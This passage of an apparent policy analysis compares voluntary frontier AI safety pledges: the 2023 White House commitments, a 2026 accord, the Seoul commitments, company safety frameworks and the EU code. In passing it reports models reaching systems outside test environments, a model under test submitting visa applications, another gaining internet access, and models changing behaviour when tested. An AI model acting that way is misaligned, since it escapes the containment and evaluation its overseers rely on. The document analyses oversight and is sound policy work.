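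The companies intend the pledge to remain in effect "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force", and the White House described it as only a first step towards binding obligations. Congress has passed no such rules since. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, but as Wang and colleagues point out, nobody revoked the companies' promises, so the promises still apply by their own terms. The clause does not specify whose regulations count, so a company could argue that European or state law has already replaced parts of the pledge. The word "intend" would make that argument easier.

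### What sixteen companies could show

Wang and colleagues, of Brown, Harvard and Stanford, wanted to know whether the companies had kept their commitments. The commitments include no test for compliance, so the researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text, with two to seven per commitment. The third commitment, for instance, became three indicators: cybersecurity practices for model weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and restricted access to the weights.

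They then looked for evidence on each of the 30 indicators for each of the 16 companies, making 480 decisions in all. They counted only evidence they had gathered by 31 December 2024 from the companies' own blog posts, research papers, model documentation, safety frameworks and similar sources, and left out leaks, press reports and outside analysis. They used an AI search tool to find more documents, which they read themselves. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its documents showed that it had done what the indicator described, and 0 if they did not or if the search found nothing.

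The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 25 of the 30 indicators (83%), and Apple scored lowest with 4 (13%). The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most capable models, took the first six places with at least 60% each. They were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, and all had signed in the first round. At least one company got full marks on six of the eight commitments, so companies could keep and document most of the pledge.

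The 16 companies scored lowest on security for model weights, averaging 17%, or 8 of a possible 48 points in total. Eleven scored zero, including Meta, Nvidia, Cohere and Stability AI, which all train their own models.

These numbers measure published evidence, and companies may behave better or worse than it suggests. Only the sixth commitment requires companies to publish anything. A company might guard its weights very well but not say how, to avoid helping thieves, so silence is easiest to defend on weight security, which has the lowest score. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, but they think most companies could reveal more without harming their security or profits. Five companies did score on weight security, which suggests they are right.

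The scores can also overstate a company's compliance, since a point shows only that the company published a convincing document. OpenAI, the top scorer, later neglected staff warnings before the Hugging Face breach. This became public through the press, which the study's rules exclude as a source.

The scores also cannot show that the pledge changed anything. All sixteen companies had signed, so the study had no non-signatories to compare them with, and the Forum's members might have tested their models anyway. Apple had signed only about five months before the cut-off date. The study does establish that outsiders who reviewed hundreds of company documents could confirm, on average, only about half of what the companies had promised.

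From this Wang and colleagues draw three recommendations for future pledges.

- **Be precise.** A commitment should name its goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it.
- **Be targeted.** A company that mostly builds on other firms' models has few weights to protect. Commitments should be written for particular companies, or for one layer of the supply chain, with a clear statement of which companies belong to it.
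- **Allow public verification.** Companies might, for example, publish a report six months after signing that goes through the commitments one by one, and explains what they changed because of the pledge.

### The accord of September 2026

By September 2026, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed tests in which their models reached systems outside the test environment (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Several industry leaders were calling for a slower pace. On 29 September, Trump hosted them for lunch at the White House, and late that evening he posted a signed accord on Truth Social.

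According to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026), which draws on reporting by Semafor and Politico, the idea had come up the week before at a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping, where Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, sat next to House Speaker Mike Johnson. Zuckerberg then discussed principles with Jensen Huang of Nvidia and sent round a draft before the lunch. Although Zuckerberg, who runs one of the companies the accord applies to, was its main author, two of Politico's sources credited Huang and administration officials with helping to shape the text.

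Trump published the document as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, explain that "super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI in general. The document is also titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" in the fullest account of the text, Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). The text fills one page, with a second for signatures, and calls for "four layers of controls and audits" at companies that train and deploy frontier models.

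1. The company puts in place "robust internal controls" to monitor its models' capabilities and their alignment, meaning whether they behave as their developers intend. The controls apply during training as well as deployment, and cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They should also ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", in the wording that Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes.
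2. An internal team checks that the controls work as intended and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of whether the controls work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

Large listed companies control their accounts in much the same way. Managers keep the books, internal auditors check the managers, an outside firm audits the result, and a board committee hears from all of them. But financial auditors work to accounting standards that others have written, and they sign an opinion that shareholders can read. The accord provides for neither outside standards nor a published opinion. Its auditors check whether controls operate "as intended", and the company decides what the controls are intended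 to do. A developer with a weak test for biological risks could therefore pass the audit by running that test consistently.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly and update their standards as models improve. They said that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations," and that they would carry out the steps whether or not a law required them.

| | Commitments of 2023 | Accord of 2026 |
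|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 16 companies in three rounds | 6 companies |
| When it applies | Mainly around the public release of new models | Training and deployment |
| Work for outsiders | Experts help to test the models | An auditor or evaluator checks the company's controls |
| Security of model weights | A separate commitment | Not among the four layers |
| Publication | A report on each significant release | Not among the four layers |
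| Role of the board | None | An independent committee receives reports |
| Relation to law | Lasts until regulation covers the same issues | Law may make sense "over time" |
| Penalty | None | None |

Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Huang for Nvidia. Trump also signed. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon came to the lunch, but Stan reports that neither company signed. Both companies had joined the 2023 pledge, which still covers them.

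Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that he also spoke of a committee of about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise". The accord's text set no dates or penalties.

### A task force and five deadlines

The president announced the overseers on 4 October. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) names the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission as the heads of a new "Super Intelligence Force". A State Department spokesman cited in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) said the task force first acted after an Anthropic model under test had submitted visa applications. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026)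 reports that by mid-October the task force was telling AI companies to report incidents and warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". This was a new demand, because none of the accord's four layers mentions reporting incidents to the government.

The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days from then, until mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle the rapid development of AI. It also ordered a report from the president's council of science advisers on three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability" (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*).

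On 3 December it met the six signatories and agreed on the first dates. The table follows the list in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) and adds what each step leaves undecided.

| Deadline | Step | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Its size, and whether it can stop a release |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Who qualifies, what the auditor may see, and when the audit ends |
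| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | When the controls must actually work |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | How strict the minimum is |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene the committee of independent directors for a first check on whether the company is keeping the accord | Whether anyone outside hears the result |

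The wording is weakest for the board. The companies "committed to" the minimum standards but "will aim to" have the committee meet, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that nobody has defined the "critical areas" the controls are to cover. It adds that the companies will also produce roadmaps for cybersecurity and biosecurity risks, and that the task force will communicate with them through the Frontier Model Forum.

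The dates are in an odd order, because each company has to hire its auditor a month before it has to have the standards that the auditor will check. The board committee is due to review compliance by the same day the standards are due, so at its first meeting it may have little more than a contract and a plan to review. Companies that had already built strong controls can move faster.

All the same, the dates make the accord more precise, because whether a company has an auditor on 1 January is less open to dispute than whether its controls are "robust". That could matter legally. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and it has used that power against firms that broke published privacy promises. It would be much easier to prove that a company had falsely claimed to have hired an auditor than that its controls were not robust, though the commission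 would still have to show that the claim could mislead customers about something they cared about. The commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is now a vice chair of the task force. But at the signing Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would deal with bad actors, and Duball noticed that he had left out the commission.

### The second pledge by the lessons of the first

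The accord was imprecise until December and has been moderately precise since. It requires a company to have a team, an auditor and a committee, but is much vaguer about what these people should look for. Wang and colleagues asked for a stated goal and for evidence that would show a company had reached it. The accord includes both for hiring an auditor, but not for what is presumably the auditor's purpose, preventing a model from breaking into someone else's computers.

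The 2026 accord is better targeted than the 2023 pledge, which gave OpenAI and Salesforce the same duty to protect model weights. The accord addresses companies that train and deploy frontier models, and five of its six signatories are best known for doing so. The sixth, Nvidia, is mainly a chip maker, though it also trains models. The accord's weakness is that Microsoft and Amazon are not signatories and no clause covers them, although both develop their own models and supply computing power to other developers.

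The accord is weakest on public verification. In this respect it is arguably a step back from the 2023 pledge, which at least required a report on each major model. The accord's four layers send information upwards, from engineers to the internal team and from the auditor to the board, but not outside the company. The companies have agreed to announce their roadmaps by the end of December, and the public will probably learn who the auditors are. But if Wang and colleagues repeated their study on the accord, they could confirm that the layers existed and would have almost no evidence of whether the layers had caught any problems.

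The 2023 commitment to publish safety reports still applies, in principle, to five of the six signatories of the 2026 pledge. xAI did not join in 2023, so it has promised the White House an audit but not a public safety report.

### For and against the accord

The signatories mostly defend the accord as a beginning. Zuckerberg called it "a start and an accord that the whole industry could come to", and Amodei, the most prominent advocate of slowing down, also called it "a start". Huang argued that safety and innovation do not conflict, since "safety is how trust is earned" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The vice president praised the general approach of working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

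The joint commitment also drew support from outside the industry. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls it "in many ways a positive step" and a path towards a standard for self-regulation, but says other questions about governing frontier AI remain unanswered. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that he thinks it balances regulation with the freedom to innovate, and that innovation includes better safety methods.

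One advantage of the accord is that Meta and xAI signed it, though neither has filed a report under the Hiroshima process. Another is that it applies during training, before the public has access to a model, when several of the year's incidents happened. The fourth layer might also help with failures inside companies. At OpenAI, staff raised concerns and executives overrode them. Under the accord, a team with direct access to independent directors could have taken those concerns to people with the power to overrule the executives. It is uncertain whether directors would use that power against a profitable release.

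Rugaber and colleagues observe that the companies were already doing, or had previously promised, some of what the accord contains. The first commitment of 2023, for example, included external testing. Robin Jia, a computer scientist also at the University of Southern California, questions putting "so much faith in self-policing" and expects hacking incidents to have more serious consequences as models improve.

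Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, goes further and argues that only legal liability, regulation and a change in "race dynamics" will reduce the harm. Race dynamics are the hardest of these for a voluntary pledge to address. If a thorough audit delays a model by six weeks, the company that waits loses customers to a rival that hires a quicker auditor, even though both have kept the accord. A company that skipped the audit would pay no fine. Each company might prefer that everyone audit properly, but the accord gives none of them a reason to go first.

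Much of the disagreement is about what the accord will lead to. If it leads to legislation, as Amodei's comment implies, its vagueness is tolerable because lawmakers can fill the gaps. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated it more as a finished achievement. Basu reports that Sacks credited the president's leadership for companies "accepting responsibility", and describes the accord as turning industry self-regulation into Washington's response. If that view prevails, the accord could delay a law by making one look unnecessary. The history of the first pledge supports this more pessimistic view. In 2023 the White House promised to pursue bipartisan legislation, and three years later the accord says only that laws may make sense "over time".

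### The firmer federal levers

The federal government has also asked to see models before the public does. In early June 2026, Trump signed the order Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security, which lets developers give national security agencies access to their most cyber-capable systems up to 30 days before release. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) stresses that the scheme is voluntary and gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch. An agency that finds something alarming can warn the company, but the order gives it no power to make the company act.

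Less than two weeks later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used a different power, export controls, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. Lawfare describes the episode in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), and adds that OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but as the article's title suggests, developers now face something close to one.

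Export control law lets the department require a licence to send specified technology abroad or share it with foreign nationals inside the United States. Breaches can lead to heavy fines and prison. A company that sells access to its models around the world and employs engineers from many countries cannot easily avoid such a restriction.

Export controls are far more binding than the accord. They are imprecise as a safety rule, however, because the law governs who may receive a technology and sets no safety test for models. A developer that wants to avoid a withdrawal therefore has to guess what will worry officials, and the safest way to find out is to show them the model early. This gives companies a strong reason to take part in the voluntary scheme, and perhaps to sign accords too, although neither text mentions the export-control action. The result is a kind of hardening, but a company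 cannot easily challenge pressure that no document describes, and the public cannot check whether officials apply it evenly.

A statute could fix both problems, and Congress has had proposals to work from. Representatives Obernolte, a Republican, and Trahan, a Democrat, drafted the Great American AI Act. OpenAI published its own proposal on 2 June, the day after Trump's order, according to Khan (2026), whose *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* reviews it provision by provision for the Institute for Security and Technology. In *a blueprint for a federal framework*, OpenAI, which signed the White House voluntary commitments, counts them among the existing "building blocks" of a national safety regime and proposes that legislators build on them.

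None of this had become law by the end of September. Trump remained opposed. Johnson, who had helped to start the accord, told reporters that the technology had "rendered obsolete" an earlier House task force's principles on AI. He also said that consensus was "elusive". Some members of Congress have instead tried to stop states from passing their own AI rules, so far without success, according to Duball. Courts have little settled law to apply when companies are sued. In its prospectus for selling shares to the public, Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims", partly because nobody yet knows which laws cover the harm a chatbot does.

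## The Seoul commitments and companies' own safety frameworks

On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen AI companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments had arranged. The commitments include a promise to hold back a dangerous model, which neither White House pledge contains. Each company promised to publish a safety framework explaining how it assesses severe risks, what it does about them and when it would hold back a model. Most of the leading developers have published one, but several have since weakened the part about holding back models.

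### The promise to stop

The text, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces, has eight paragraphs under three outcomes.

1. Companies manage risks. They assess each frontier model before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, explain which safeguards will keep the risk below them, and describe what they will do if a model reaches one.
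2. Companies are accountable. They assign roles and resources to this work and keep reviewing their internal rules.
3. Companies are open with outsiders, including governments. They report on how they apply the commitments and explain what part, if any, outsiders play in assessing risks.

In the fourth paragraph of the Seoul text, the companies commit, "in the extreme", "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguards can keep its risks below the thresholds. Each company also agrees to decide in advance how much help with a biological weapon is too much, which the OECD, UNESCO and Hiroshima texts leave open.

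The company also makes nearly all of the judgments. It sets the threshold, tests its own model and decides whether the remaining risk is low enough. Its home government advises on the threshold only "as appropriate". A note at the end says it "should be possible to assess" whether a model has crossed a threshold, but doesn't specify who would do this.

Companies may withhold information from the public if publishing it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* highlighted this exception in its report of the signing. A less conspicuous clause allows the companies' "approaches" described in paragraphs I to VIII to evolve, as long as the companies publish their reasons. Because the promise to stop is in paragraph IV, a company can argue that the commitments let it revise even that promise if it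 explains why.

The Seoul commitments and a proposal by Anthropic are the least demanding of the nine texts on frontier AI compared in *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper by the Washington think tank CSIS. CSIS thinks this probably reflects negotiations with the companies in the weeks before the summit. The Seoul commitments repeat most of the 2023 White House pledge as "best practices" and, like that pledge, leave out whistleblower protection.

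The first signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI. MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI, and the American start-up Magic joined in February 2025. The list is far more international than those of the White House pledges and includes companies from France, South Korea, China and the United Arab Emirates. Alibaba and DeepSeek have not signed.

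Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the first international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the promise to halt but said regulation would have to accompany it. An earlier agreement had already given some reason to doubt such promises. At the previous summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, four developers had agreed to let the UK's AI Safety Institute test their models before release. By late April 2024, three had yet to provide that access, according to a Politico report cited by Computer Weekly.

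### How the idea reached Seoul

A few companies already had safety frameworks before the Seoul commitments extended the practice to many more. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) traces the idea to a 2023 proposal by METR itself, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, publicly promising not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. OpenAI followed in December with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, a few days before the summit.

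All three policies follow an if-then rule. If tests show that a model has a certain dangerous capability, the company must have certain safeguards in place before it goes further. This suits developers because they can put off expensive safeguards until a model needs them. It also lets people agree on what a company should do when dangerous models arrive, even if they disagree about when that will be.

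By the time of the Seoul summit, the three companies with the most developed policies had already met most of the commitments. The commitments mattered more for the other thirteen companies, several of which had published no such policy.

### A biological risk in OpenAI's framework

The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from 2025, shows how a company can set a threshold for a risk and use it to make a decision. One risk it tracks is that a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

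The framework has two thresholds for biological and chemical threats. A model reaches "High" if it gives novices (people with only basic relevant training) meaningful help in creating a known threat. The baseline is the tools available in 2021, so help that a novice could have got from a search engine that year does not count. A model reaches "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can use laboratory tools to make a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention.

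OpenAI then tests the model, trying to draw out its full abilities, because a less thorough test could fail to show that the model has reached the threshold. In early 2025, for example, OpenAI judged that its deep research product, before safeguards, was "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats.

The definition of "High" implies comparing novices who have the model with novices who do not. The most direct way to do this is a controlled experiment called a human uplift trial. Anthropic ran such trials with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the method is feasible. But in July 2026 the Future of Life Institute found that none of the nine companies it grades had run one for the flagship model it examined. Developers can instead test a model with questions that biologists helped write, but these measure the model's knowledge better than they measure what a novice could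 do with the model.

OpenAI's staff record the test results in a Capabilities Report and the planned protections in a Safeguards Report. At "High", the company needs security controls during development and, before deployment, safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, which might include blocking questions about growing a pathogen. At "Critical", it also needs safeguards during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model.

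OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the reports, assesses the remaining risk and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership, which then decides. The leaders may accept some remaining risk and may decide without the group. A board committee can review their decision, and the board can reverse it. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI 90% for the advisory group and 90% for the board committee. No other company scored higher on either. The Future of Life Institute, however, recommends that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override the group.

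Neither "meaningful" help nor "sufficiently" small risk comes with a number, so the decision still depends largely on the leaders' judgement.

### What the signatories delivered

The companies had promised to publish their frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Twelve of the twenty signatories have published one, some after the deadline. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM summarised its existing practices instead, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on devices. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute still found no framework from Mistral or Zhipu, now called Z.ai.

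The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, graded the first sixteen signatories in its Seoul Commitment Tracker. In February 2025, just after the deadline, it reported that ten of them, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise. Anthropic got the best grade, a B-, and six companies got an F. The group found vague thresholds at every company, including OpenAI and Microsoft.

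Stelling and colleagues, at the non-profit SaferAI, scored the twelve frameworks from 0 to 100% on each of 65 criteria taken from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Firm commitments ("we will") scored higher than tentative ones ("we may consider"). Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. The researchers deliberately set a high bar, so the percentages are not comparable to school grades, but a company that copied the best provision from its peers on every criterion would still score only 51%.

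Every company scored below 25% for defining its acceptable level of risk in terms an outsider could verify, which is close to the main thing the companies promised in Seoul. Most also scored zero for having an executive in charge of risk, a role that banks have had for decades and that requires no new science.

The Future of Life Institute's panel gave separate grades for safety frameworks in July 2026. Its categories come from SaferAI, which also supplied evidence, so the panel's assessment and SaferAI's are not fully independent. The table also includes METR's December 2025 findings on which frameworks contain conditions for halting work.

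| Company | SaferAI score, 2025 | Index grade for framework, July 2026 | Conditions for halting development | Conditions for halting deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | Yes | Yes |
| G42 | 24% | Not graded | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | 21% | C- | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | 18% | Not graded | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | 18% | Not graded | No | Yes |
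| xAI | 16% | D | No | Yes |
| Nvidia | 16% | Not graded | Yes | No |
| Magic | 11% | Not graded | Yes | No |
| Naver | 10% | Not graded | No | Yes |
| Cohere | 8% | Not graded | No | No |

SaferAI's researchers disclose that it helped write the framework of G42, which came third. Anthropic's SaferAI score and its entries in the last two columns are for a version of its policy that it replaced in February 2026.

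Every signatory promised to stop both development and deployment in the extreme case, but only six of the twelve frameworks have conditions for stopping both, and Cohere's has none for either. Cohere does explain why it leaves out the danger of models that act or copy themselves without human control. It considers the research on that danger too immature.

Meta places above Google DeepMind in SaferAI's ranking but below it in the index. Stelling and colleagues had noticed the same disagreement with an earlier edition of the index and attributed it to method. They scored only what each framework commits a company to, and Meta's described more fully how a catastrophe might happen. A well-written framework does not guarantee that the company will follow it. xAI's framework committed it to sharing evaluation results, but it released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers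 usually report them.

*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026) reports that Mistral, which came last in the index overall, says it penalises developers who publish their weights, even though their customers can add whatever safety controls they need. Mistral also says it is risky for a handful of companies to decide in private what is safe for everyone. The article adds that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic risk and that several of its graders share its concerns. These points may justify discounting the grades a little, but they do not explain why Mistral has no framework, which it promised on the same terms as everyone else. A developer that publishes its weights cannot recall them, so it has more need than most to decide carefully before release.

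### Companies that rewrite their own promises

The main weakness of these frameworks is that companies can change their own promises. Anthropic, which published the first framework, is the most prominent example. Until February 2026, its policy committed it to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place, whatever other companies did. The third version removed that commitment. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic now promises only to consider a pause, depending on what competitors do.

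Anthropic published a long explanation, arguing mainly that if one careful developer stops while others carry on, companies with weaker safeguards will develop the dangerous capability anyway, and the careful developer will lose its influence over them. The previous version of the policy contained a milder form of this reasoning. Anthropic might lower its safeguards where competitors lacked equivalent ones, because its contribution to the total risk would be small.

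The index's reviewers called such changes a "moving goalpost", and one wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The dropped commitment came up again in a public statement against the company in November 2026. The critics mainly worry about a race to the bottom. If every company measures its safeguards against its competitors', one company lowering its standards gives all the others a reason to follow.

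Anthropic's argument is stronger for some risks than for others. If a rival's model already helps novices make a known pathogen, withholding a second model with the same ability changes little. But a model that might escape its developer's control is dangerous no matter how careless competitors are. Competition was also not new in February 2026. Anthropic already had many rivals when it made the promise in 2023, and a promise to stop alone is useful only when others do not stop.

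Other companies made changes with less explanation. Stelling and colleagues compared successive versions of Google DeepMind's and xAI's frameworks and found several places where firm wording had become looser.

| Company and subject | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind: threshold for a model that speeds up AI research | "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" from the rates of 2020 to 2024 | "substantially accelerating from historical rates" |
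| Google DeepMind: the written argument that a model is safe enough | "will be updated" | "may be updated if deemed necessary" |
| Google DeepMind: who oversees decisions | Three named councils | "appropriate governance function" |
| xAI: outside testing of safeguards | A commitment | No commitment |
| xAI: contact with law enforcement | Notify "immediately" | "may notify" |

Google DeepMind's later version also lets the company justify releasing a model by arguing that it adds little risk compared with competitors' models. The index's reviewers concluded that Google DeepMind had in effect voided its earlier pause commitments and that Meta had weakened its own. They also criticised OpenAI's updated framework for letting the company adjust its requirements in response to what competitors do.

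xAI's sequence of events looks worst. Its draft framework of February 2025 contained specific capability thresholds. In July it released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyberattack tests. The final framework, published in August, omitted those thresholds. xAI may have dropped them because it learned that it had set them badly, or because they were an obstacle. It gave no clear reason, so outsiders cannot tell which.

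Some revisions are improvements. The same update at Google DeepMind added manipulation and misalignment to the dangers it covers. A company's internal practice can also become stricter even as the wording of its policy becomes looser. The Seoul text addresses this by requiring companies to publish their reasons for a change, which Anthropic did. Its revision met that standard, even though it removed the commitment that had made the policy notable.

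By June 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had expressed support. The Future of Life Institute points out that each would act only if well-funded developers in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on identical terms that everyone could verify. No company has offered to go first, and nobody has defined what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would judge.

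### An outside review and OpenAI's new rules

Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, uses a three-condition test of accountability from the political scientist Mark Bovens. Outsiders must be able to see what the company does, they must be able to make it justify itself, and someone must be able to impose consequences. Published frameworks alone do only a little to meet the first condition.

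METR went further in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in October 2026. Anthropic had claimed in the report that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July 2026. METR agreed as a best guess, but its reasons were less reassuring than that conclusion.

Stelling and colleagues describe three broad ways to argue that a model is safe: showing that it lacks dangerous abilities, that controls would prevent harm even if it had them, or that it is unlikely to attempt anything harmful. METR relied mainly on the limits of the models' abilities, and gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. The argument from limited abilities gets weaker as models become more capable. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident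 that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Part of the difficulty, which Rost also raises, is that recent models can recognise when someone is testing them and change their behaviour.

METR had also seen examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version. They led it to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so a careful reader of the published report alone would have been too confident. This is a strong argument for giving reviewers confidential access. Anthropic also deserves credit for letting METR see the material and criticise it in public. Anthropic's previous policy had promised outside reviews about once a year, but only of whether the company followed its own procedures, while METR examined whether the conclusion was right. METR cannot impose consequences, however, so Anthropic can carry on as before if it disagrees with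 the review.

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026 because a research model had gained limited internet access. It revised its rules after the incident and described the new arrangements in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and the company's strongest models continually test the containment for weaknesses. A central system can stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are evidence-backed arguments that a model's risks are acceptable. A model must pass one review before it moves from research to use by staff and another before release.

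The pause is evidence against the most pessimistic view of the frameworks. OpenAI stopped work on its best models even though its framework gives its leaders wide discretion. Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model in April 2026 because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. It released a version with more safeguards to the public only in June. Both companies held back when they saw a concrete danger. But spending eleven days repairing containment, or two months adding safeguards, is a much smaller sacrifice for a developer than giving up a model altogether, which the Seoul commitments require in the extreme case.

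The review before staff use addresses a problem that the Future of Life Institute had raised in July. OpenAI had told the institute that outside testers finished their work only after staff had used a model widely within the company. Staff can give a model access to valuable code and internal systems, so a dangerous model can do damage long before its release. The new review would solve this problem if OpenAI waits for the outside testers' results before letting staff use the model.

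## The EU code of practice: a voluntary text attached to a binding law

The European Union has indirectly made safety frameworks part of a binding law. The AI Act of 2024 puts broad duties on the developers of the most powerful models, and a separate, voluntary code of practice explains how to fulfil them. A developer that doesn't sign the code still has these duties, and since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, can fine it for neglecting them.

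### Four duties and ten commitments

Under the Act, a company that develops a model and puts it on the EU market is its "provider". Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Article 55 adds four duties for providers of models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes such risk when training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), a computer's basic arithmetic steps. Campos (2025), in *The EU Code of Practice*, equates this with the scale of GPT-4. The Commission can also designate models below this threshold.

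The code has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters cover all general-purpose models, while the safety and security chapter covers only those with systemic risk. The ten commitments in that chapter specify details that Article 55 leaves open.

| Duty in Article 55 | What it leaves open | Main commitments in the code |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing | Which tests are good enough | 3 (risk analysis) |
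| Assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level | Which risks, and how much is too much | 1 (framework), 2 (identifying risks), 4 (deciding whether they are acceptable), 5 (safety measures), 8 (responsibilities within the company) |
| Report serious incidents "without undue delay" | What is serious, and how many days a company has | 9 (incident reporting) |
| Ensure an "adequate" level of cybersecurity | Adequate against whom | 6 (security measures) |

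Commitments 7 and 10 cover the reports and records that the Commission can use to check whether developers keep the other commitments. The three scales of legalization are obligation, delegation and precision. The Act is high on obligation and delegation but low on precision, and the code adds much of the precision the Act lacks.

### What signing brings

A signatory may rely on the code to show that it complies with the Act. Other providers have to show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses. In practice, they have to explain how they meet each duty, probably by comparing their measures with the code's.

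The benefit is less than a full safe harbour. The code states that following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. The Act reserves a stronger benefit, a legal presumption of conformity, for providers that follow a harmonised standard. Providers can rely on the code only until such a standard exists.

Signing also has practical advantages. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, cites Commission guidelines under which signatories can expect "increased trust" and other companies can expect more, and more detailed, requests for information. The Act also requires the Commission to take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine, so signing might reduce a fine but doesn't prevent one.

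### Drafting under pressure

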